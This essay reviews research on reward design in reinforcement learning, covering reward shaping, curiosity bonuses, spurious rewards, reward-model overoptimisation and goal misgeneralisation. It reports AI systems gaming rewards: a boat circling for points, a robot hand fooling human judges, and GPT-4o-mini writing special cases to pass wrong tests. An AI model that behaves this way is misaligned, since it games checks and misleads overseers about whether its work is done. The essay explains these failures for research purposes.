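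Suppose, for example, that the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the cyclist earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer but loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 40 metres across earns 40 points per lap, because the cyclist gets closer during half of each lap, so 26 laps earn more than reaching the goal. An equal penalty for moving away would cancel the points gained on each lap, as the theorem on reward shaping requires. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually solve the combined task, so their experience is a warning about only one way of rewarding progress.

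Marklund and colleagues show that a much smaller mistake can be enough. In their example, an agent waits in one state, passes through a second and reaches its goal in a third, then returns to the first. Suppose the goal earns 100 points, each step in the second state loses 1, and waiting earns 0 but lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step.

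A designer who sees that the middle state leads to the goal might give it 5 points instead of −1. Going round now earns 105 points, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the middle state earns 5 per step, so the best policy under the faulty reward is to stay there forever. Under the original reward, that policy scores −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The reward in this example can fail because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay at the step before it indefinitely. The hungry creature could also have stayed by the water indefinitely, but it could eat many times on each visit to the food, and the bonus for drinking was tiny. Before rewarding a useful step, a designer can therefore check how often the agent can repeat it and how much reward the agent would give up by going on to the goal.

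The same mistake can arise when a computer learns the reward from people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips of a game may prefer the one in which the player seems about to win, even if neither player has scored. Standard methods treat that preference as a sign of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions with very short clips, such a method learns the long-term value of each state and mistakes it for the reward. They cite an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which a program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

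Their theorem about slight mistakes covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work. But it shows that a policy rewarded for useful steps may never complete the task, so we can't assume that it will at worst complete the task the way a human would.

### Learning from curiosity alone

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including many Atari games, without rewarding them for points, winning or any other goal set by the designer. Each agent tried to predict what would happen after each action, and its reward was the size of its prediction error. It therefore received less reward in situations it had learned to predict and more in new ones.

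The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it might have indirectly taught the agent that dying was bad. Agents often learned to survive anyway, because death usually sends a player back to the beginning, which the agent has seen many times and can predict easily. The better version of the curious agent outscored random play in about three-quarters of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent reached 11 levels.

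These results show that a reward can produce behaviour the designer likes even when it isn't based on the goal. But beating random play is a weak test, and commercial games suit this reward unusually well. Their makers put new scenes and enemies further on to keep players interested, so an agent that seeks surprises tends to make progress. An office robot with the same reward might knock over a vase to see how it breaks. Burda and colleagues found a similar weakness when they put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. The random pictures kept surprising the agent, and it learned much more slowly.

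Curiosity is often more useful as an addition to the score. In a companion paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues compared agents trained with and without a bonus for unfamiliar scenes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent must make a long sequence of correct moves to earn its first points, the average score was 8,152 with the bonus and 2,497 without it. The goal was the same in both cases, and agents came closer to it when they were also rewarded for something else. The bonus did not help in every game they tried.

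### Rewards written by a language model

Singh and colleagues could try thousands of rewards because their creatures lived in tiny grids. For complicated robots, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the exhaustive search with a language model, GPT-4, that wrote rewards as computer code. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards based on the simulated environment's code and a description of the task. *Eureka* trained a policy with each reward and measured how well the policy did the task. GPT-4 then received a summary of the best candidate's results and wrote 16 more, for five rounds in all.

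The rewards from this process beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The researchers used the same learning algorithm for both, with settings that worked well for the human rewards. They also trained policies on the measure of success alone, and these generally did worse than policies trained on Eureka's more detailed rewards. Some of Eureka's best rewards scored behaviour very differently from the human ones, and a few were negatively correlated with them.

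Each Eureka search tried 80 rewards and kept the one that did best on the designers' measure, while the human experts did not get to repeat their work under the same rules. This gave Eureka a clear advantage, so the comparison is better evidence that people's first good reward can be improved than that GPT-4 understands rewards better than people do.

A reward that scores best in simulation may also fit the measure of success too closely. In a 2024 follow-up, *DrEureka*, the researchers used the method to train a real four-legged robot. They had to ask the language model to include safe behaviour in the reward, because otherwise its rewards produced running that looked fast in simulation but did not work on the robot. The unnatural walking in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is a similar problem.

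### When random rewards raise a score

So far, the alternative rewards have contained useful information about the task or the learner's experience of it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested rewards that contained much less. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model from Alibaba, with several rewards, each of which scored a response as either 1 or 0. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before this training.

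| What earned the reward | Rise in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues saw a large improvement when they rewarded correct answers, but most of it also appeared when they rewarded answers at random. If they had tested only the correct reward, they might have credited the improvement to rewarding correct answers. Suppose a training run succeeds with probability 0.8 if the reward works and 0.7 if it doesn't. A successful run is then weak evidence that the reward works, because success is only about 1.1 times as likely when it does, compared with 8 times in the earlier calculation.

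Results differed for the other model families. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models improved substantially with correct rewards but hardly at all with random or wrong ones. Meta's Llama models also gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some became worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math's habit, before this training, of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its responses, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the others. Training with any of the rewards made it write code more often, and with the random reward it did so in over 90% of responses. Simply making it begin its responses with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

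It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a habit, since they should push it down as often as up when the group's average score is the baseline. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how much an update can change the probability of each word. With a limit of 20%, a word's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced the steady improvement, although performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

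*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for a Llama model. It offers a different explanation, which is that the Qwen model may have seen the test problems before. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for the Llama model. On a test that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. In Shao and colleagues' own results, correct rewards also had a clear advantage on problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training with such rewards activates memorised answers.

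Part of the improvement may have come from a poor starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's official prompt format considerably lowered the untrained model's score, so some of the training may just have taught it to cope with the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims that reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least show that it beats prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

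Neither clipping nor memorisation seems to explain all the results. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the effect of clipping is too weak to teach a model anything useful, and they found gains from random rewards in Llama models too. They think random rewards harm stronger models less because those models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

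Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model could not have memorised. They compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its general training on text and one from slightly later, after it had begun to train on more carefully chosen material. They then trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With responses from the earlier version, the later version improved by 4.5 points on average and the earlier one by 0.6. With responses from the later version, the later version improved by 13.7 points and the earlier one by 2.9. The starting version therefore affected the gains even when the responses and rewards were the same.

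One of the later version's 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%, although the average gain in that group was 4.5 points. Random rewards can improve a model by chance, but someone has to test the results to find out which run improved. A company that trained 16 models this way and released the best would be using information about correct answers to choose the model, even though the rewards contained none.

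*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues themselves write that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvement in ability. It is well established, however, that a higher score after training does not by itself show that the reward caused it. Researchers need a comparison with an uninformative reward, and preferably more than one model family and a test that the models were not trained on.

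Even on Qwen, correct rewards improved performance more than the other rewards did. Only with correct rewards did the model's use of code rise at first and then fall as it became better at reasoning in ordinary language. For most of the models, it mattered that the reward was correct. On OLMo, for example, little besides rewarding correct answers produced a substantial gain.

### Learning rules found by search

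Engineers could have inherited both their rewards and their learning algorithms from earlier work. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a new learning algorithm. The researchers included Satinder Singh, who had worked on the hungry creature experiment.

The researchers began with many agents playing different games and a second neural network, which replaced a formula such as Q-learning's in calculating how each agent should change after its experiences. This network received the agents' actions, rewards and predictions, but the researchers did not specify how to combine them. A computer then adjusted the network so that the agents it trained would earn more reward. After a search on 57 Atari games, the resulting rule did better on those games than established human-designed algorithms. It also did well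 in games that were not used in the search.

The agents had to make some predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and the researchers found that these often anticipated important events, such as a large reward. Some of the rule's useful methods resembled ones that people had already invented, such as using later predictions to correct earlier ones. This makes it less likely that those methods are popular only because students learn them.

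The experiment provides much less evidence about whether to reward good outcomes. The agents received game points as their reward, and the computer also judged each version of the rule by total reward. The search could therefore replace the existing formula but not the aim of maximising total reward. Singh's 2009 experiments instead kept Q-learning and changed the reward.

### A good default

Rewarding only the final goal is not always the best way to reach it. Singh's and Sorg's experiments show this for simple learners, and the results from curiosity bonuses and Eureka show it for neural networks. These findings support Turner's claim that the habit of rewarding only the final goal may have kept researchers from considering alternatives. For example, researchers would have found no reason in the theory of optimal policies to reward the creature for drinking.

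But the alternatives that worked best were still tied to the goal. The best reward for the creature still gave far more for eating than for anything else, and Montezuma players with a curiosity bonus also earned points from the game. Even the curiosity-only experiments used games in which making progress means seeing new things. The evidence favours starting with a reward for the intended outcome and adding to it when the learner cannot make progress, which is close to the modest claim that Turner grants.

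A plain reward also needs no search, an advantage that tends to be missed in these comparisons. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards to find a better one for a creature in a world of 36 squares. Designers who guess at a reward instead of searching may end up with a cyclist that rides in circles. More capable learners may also need less help from the reward, as Sorg's bird did once it could see far enough ahead. It is only a conjecture that this trend extends to large neural networks, which have many limits of their own.

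Searching for a good reward requires a separate way to measure success. If the office robot's designers have an accurate simulator that counts rubbish and broken vases, they can have a computer try 80 rewards and keep the one that leaves the cleanest rooms. If they have only the faulty bin sensor, they will probably end up with the reward that best teaches the robot to exploit the sensor.

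## Experiments in which the reward measured the wrong thing

Like the office robot with the faulty bin sensor, many real programs have earned high rewards while failing at their task. Sometimes this happened by accident, and sometimes researchers caused it deliberately to learn when it happens. The deliberate experiments use two scores. The proxy is the reward used in training, and the true reward is a separate measure that the researchers treat as the real goal.

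### A boat that never finished the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for completing the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained a program with the game's score as its reward, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. This was reasonable, because a player who follows the route passes the targets on the way.

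The program found a lagoon where three targets reappeared soon after the boat knocked them over. It learned to steer in a circle, timing its turns to hit each target just as the target reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

Suppose, for illustration, that the full course takes two minutes and has 30 targets, each worth 1 point. A boat that stays in the lagoon and hits three targets every ten seconds earns 36 points in the same time, 20% more. If the targets did not reappear, the boat would earn 3 points there and have to move on. The same reward can therefore be harmless on one course and faulty on another.

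DeepMind (2020) later described the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That fits the theorem of Ng and colleagues, because nothing cancels the points the boat collects on each lap. But OpenAI's researchers were using the game's existing score, not adding points to help the program learn. The game's makers had designed that score for people, who already knew they were supposed to finish.

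### Cases from a wider collection

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Some are successes, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Because the accounts were chosen for being surprising, they cannot show how often rewards fail, but they do show several ways rewards fail.

In the game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Programs do this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore commonly train them on the game's score, which also rewards collecting gold, killing monsters and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters there.

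Another group trained teams of programs to fight battles in StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies had shields that grew back. The programs let these shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units. In experiments without the extra reward for damage, the programs moved their units outside the area where they could control them, and StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought quite well for them. The reward was reasonable in this second case, and the researchers solved the problem by changing the simulator.

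Human judgement can also be a faulty measure. In a 2017 experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Dharna and colleagues think it would be a mistake to simply blame whoever wrote the reward. They write that most experienced researchers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most rewards, and that researchers should not trust a new reward even after extensive testing.

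### When a more capable agent does worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable programs exploit faulty rewards more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable values as the smallest. They then measured each network's true reward.

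| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Abrupt fall |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No fall |
| Epidemic | No weight on political cost | Abrupt fall |
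| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Fall, but not abrupt |

In the third row, the network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

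Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If the car on the slip road merges, all 20 travel at 50 miles an hour. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 60 and the average speed of all 20 is 57. Stopping therefore improves the proxy, average speed, even though the person in the stopped car never arrives.

The change came suddenly at a certain network size, so an engineer who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. A check for correlation would not have revealed the problem either, because in most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across ordinary episodes. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had already approved. Every detector did worse than chance, or only slightly better, on at least one task.

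Forms of capability other than network size also mattered. In the traffic task, the true reward fell when the network could control acceleration more precisely. In Riverraid, one proxy did not lower the true reward as networks grew, but it did when training lasted longer.

Some of these results depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They count as failures only because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units of insulin, and the larger networks spent more on insulin than they saved on visits. Many patients would accept that cost. The stopped cars are stronger evidence of a faulty reward, since hardly any driver would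 want to stay stopped on a slip road indefinitely.

### How far to push a stand-in for human judgement

Companies that use RLHF train language models to score well with a reward model, which is a proxy for what people prefer. At first a higher score usually means better answers, but beyond some point the answers get worse as the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. Finding that point takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges.

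In one experiment, researchers treated the scores of a "gold" model with 6 billion adjustable values as the truth. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion values. Then they optimised a language model to score well on a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

They did this in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-*n*, involves no further training of the language model, which writes *n* answers to each question and gives the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

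KL = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of answer *y*, and π(y) is its probability after optimisation. If nothing has changed, KL is 0. For best-of-*n*, they used the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of KL, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in gold score, and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce them later. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives these results:

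| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Improvement in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers produces the highest proxy score here, but a worse result than choosing from ten. The researchers chose their best-of-*n* formula using data from at most 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up when they tested it on 60,000.

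Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose true quality and the proxy's error are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average in true quality, so a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

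Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Engineers often add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

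"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from its starting point, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is evidence against a general rule that bigger models exploit a reward more, though it isn't strong evidence, because the paper tested only two sizes and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

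*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model also overoptimise. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results, but a simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

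Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of extra comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from the bottom of that range to the top takes 500 times as many comparisons but increases this square root by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for the square root, but the square root did better for the larger proxies.

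All three studies treated a model's judgement as the truth. When people are the judges, what they choose in a comparison can also differ from what they want, as the robot hand in front of the camera illustrates. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so their rule still needs testing with reinforcement learning and human judges.

### When a proxy cannot mislead

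These experiments leave open whether a carefully chosen proxy could be safe no matter how hard a program optimised it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues answered this question mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a pair of rewards hackable if some policy has a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. Switching to that policy would look like progress but lower the true return.

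"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. That makes the proxy hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner than a set with a lower one.

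That second result depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability:

| Policy | Proxy return (attic and bedroom) | True return (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first policy now has the better proxy return and the worse true return. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if this cannot happen for any two policies. Their results hold in every MDP with a finite number of states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. If policies may choose actions with any probabilities, they proved that a pair is unhackable only when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, or when one gives every policy the same return and so cannot guide learning.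 If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, some less trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

This is a demanding standard. The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but not that training is likely to make it. The rewards for Swift and OpenAI Five were almost certainly hackable in this sense, since neither ranked every possible policy by its chance of winning, yet both programs beat champions. Skalse and colleagues accept that their strict definition weakens the practical conclusion. They still suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise, which is close to Turner's position. The theorem supports his criticism of the bold claim that designers should find a reward no system could game, but it does little to weaken the modest claim.

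### Learning the format of an answer

Verifiable rewards use a program instead of an imperfect judge to check whether the answer is right, but they can still reward the wrong thing. The program must first find the answer in the text, so engineers often give some reward for putting it in a required form. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's account of runs that went wrong, mentions one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A reward for format can produce this pattern.

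Suppose a model earns 0.5 points for the right format and 1 point for a correct answer. It can reason at length or answer briefly. Long answers sometimes hit a length limit before the model has written the final line, so only 60% have the right format. Short answers always do, but fewer of them are correct:

| Style | Right format | Correct | Reward with separate points | Reward if format counts only when correct |
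|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 60% | 40% | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Short answer | 100% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.45 |

With separate points, training favours short answers, and accuracy falls from 40% to 30% while the reward rises. In the last column, which assumes that every correct answer also has the right format, long reasoning earns more. When a model exploits a reward with several parts, Verma likewise recommends making the other rewards depend on correctness. Verma also recommends checking each part separately whenever the total rises while test results fall.

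A very hard problem can cause a related failure even when the reward weights are sensible. If none of a model's eight attempts is correct, their scores can differ only because of format, so the update can teach only format. Once all eight have the right format, their scores are equal and the model stops learning from that problem.

Rewarding a model for its formatting sometimes improves its accuracy, however, as Shao and colleagues found when they rewarded a Qwen model for boxing its answers. Engineers have to measure accuracy separately to know whether it has improved.

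### Is bad measurement the whole problem?

A defender of the practice can reply that these failures show how well rewards work. The boat learned precise timing to collect points, and the StarCraft programs learned exactly when to stop attacking. If the designers had measured the right thing, the same training might have produced programs that raced and fought very well. On this view, engineers should keep the method and improve the measurements.

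Much of the evidence supports this reply. Depth cues stopped the robot hand from fooling its judges, and Gao and colleagues got better answers with better proxies. AlphaZero and TD-Gammon had no such loophole to exploit because their rewards matched the intended outcome exactly. The failures also don't support the idea that designers should stop rewarding good outcomes, since OpenAI wanted its agent to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets.

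Designers often can't reward the outcome they want. In NetHack it happens too rarely for an agent to learn from it, and in RLHF there is no direct way to measure it. Designers then have to choose a measurable stand-in, so a method that works only with a perfect stand-in is itself flawed.

The quality of a measure can also change as a system becomes more capable or is optimised further. Average speed was an adequate reward for the small neural networks in Pan's traffic experiments but a bad one for the large networks. Gao's proxies were useful up to a certain KL divergence and misleading beyond it. Testing a reward on today's system can therefore show that it works at that level of capability and optimisation, but not that it will work for a stronger system or after longer training.

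Rewards also control behaviour less tightly in general than the reply implies. Reports of reward hacking come from runs in which the program learned to score well, and many runs fail before that. When training succeeds, designers can rely on getting a policy that does well on what they measured. How well it does what they intended depends on how closely the measure matches their intention across all the policies that training might find, and nobody can inspect all of those in advance.

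The office robot's designers therefore should not judge it only by the sensor count it was trained on. They need a second check, such as a person who visits the rooms, and they should stop training when that check gets worse, even if the count is still rising. In the StarCraft experiments, the reward was rising and the researchers thought all was well until they looked at what the units were doing.

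## How rewarded behaviour carries over to new situations

Someone who visits the rooms can discover that the bin sensor is faulty, but she sees only how the robot behaves there. Even if the reward is correct in every room, the robot may misbehave in the next building, like the robot that learned to bin white paper. This can happen because two policies that act identically in training earn the same reward, even if they would act differently elsewhere.

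Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call such a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system could still do the intended task, perhaps after a little more tuning, and its behaviour fits some other task instead. A robot that gets stuck against a wall because someone mounted its camera upside down doesn't count. "Goal" here describes the behaviour and doesn't imply that the network represents a goal or wants anything.

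### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a computer game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

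The reward was correct, since it would have given an agent 10 points for reaching the coin wherever it lay. But in training, getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

The researchers repeated the training with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. With random placement in only 2% of levels, agents missed the coin much less often, and raising that share helped further. Even a few such levels can matter because they make the two rules earn different rewards. Suppose each coin is worth 10 points, and an agent that always runs right bumps into a randomly placed coin 60% of the time. Over 100 levels with the coin at the end, running right and seeking the coin both earn 1,000 points. If two of the levels have randomly placed coins, seeking the coin still earns 1,000, but running right earns 980 + 12 = 992. The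 difference is less than 1%, but without it the reward cannot favour either rule.

A little variety helped less in a maze where an agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner probably still brought it close enough to the cheese to earn most of the reward.

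In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then offered them a red line and a yellow gem, the agents went for the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because the training reward contained no information about whether colour or shape mattered, even if the designers knew which one they meant.

It can also be difficult to tell which rule an agent has learned, because its actions and its reward predictions can follow different rules. The CoinRun agents used one network output to choose actions and another to predict future reward. The predictions followed the rule "be at the wall", as they were highest beside the end wall whether or not a coin was there. The actions followed the rule "go right". When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

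Besides more varied rewards, further learning in new situations may help. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin when it continued learning in levels with moved coins, without any reward information there. The agent needed access to the new levels, so this would help the office robot's designers only if they could collect experience from the new buildings before relying on the robot.

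### An agent that followed the wrong guide

Langosco and colleagues set out to produce misgeneralisation, but one of Shah's cases came from an agent that other researchers had trained for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from episode to episode. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. For part of some training episodes, a second character was present and visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow this character and to remember the route after it had gone.

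Shah and colleagues replaced this expert with a character that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent could have detected the error, because its inputs included the rewards it had just received. But the expert it followed in training had never been wrong, so the agent had never needed to learn to stop following after a penalty.

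The agent received no training updates during the test, so the penalties did not correct it. Branwen's two-lever network could adapt without an update only because the better lever had changed many times during its training.

An agent can learn the wrong rule even when its training includes evidence against that rule. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid game where it earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points but protected it from monsters. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, so it gathered fewer apples. A strong preference for shields had scored well in training, even though only apples earned points. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost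 exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

These experiments show that a correct reward is not enough, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails, because Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to go wrong. The obvious remedy is more varied training, but designers have to anticipate which variations matter. The office robot's designers might vary the colour of the rubbish but overlook that all their training rooms have carpets.

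### Good answers with suspicious reasoning

In all these cases the test differed from the training. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) reports unwanted behaviour even when the training and test problems were of the same kind and every training example ended in a good answer.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating its particular inputs as a special case, which they counted as a hack.

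To create the training data, the researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and warned the model that it would otherwise get no reward. The model then hacked in 28% of its responses. The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model and their own inspection to remove any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. They kept only good outputs to rule out the usual explanation for hacking, which is that training rewarded it by mistake.

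The researchers then deleted the instruction and trained the model to give the same honest responses to ordinary requests. Hacking rose significantly on new problems, and the model hacked nearly as often as one trained entirely on hacks with the instruction left in. When they trained on honest responses and left the instruction in, hacking fell.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. It mentioned the test cases in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considered a workaround for the incorrect tests but then wrote a correct program. Training made the whole response more probable, including this reasoning, and a model that more often considers hacking the tests will sometimes do it.

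Training on the same responses increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, however, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. This shared result makes it less likely that GPT-4o-mini was only picking up hidden patterns in its own writing, since such patterns usually affect only closely related models.

The experiment trained the model to imitate selected responses, a form of supervised learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model trains with the same instructions it had when it produced the response, so this problem would not arise in the same way. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

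Their post started a dispute over how new the result was. Turner, who mentored the project and had suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour, called it a win for his view that reward strengthens the computations leading up to it. He wrote that before 2022 most people had thought of reinforcement learning as a sieve, or as a carrot and stick. Oliver Daniels replied that researchers had already widely discussed systems that score well for the wrong reasons. Someone else answered that those discussions concerned systems whose good behaviour served a wrong goal, whereas this model had picked up a habit that did not improve its score.

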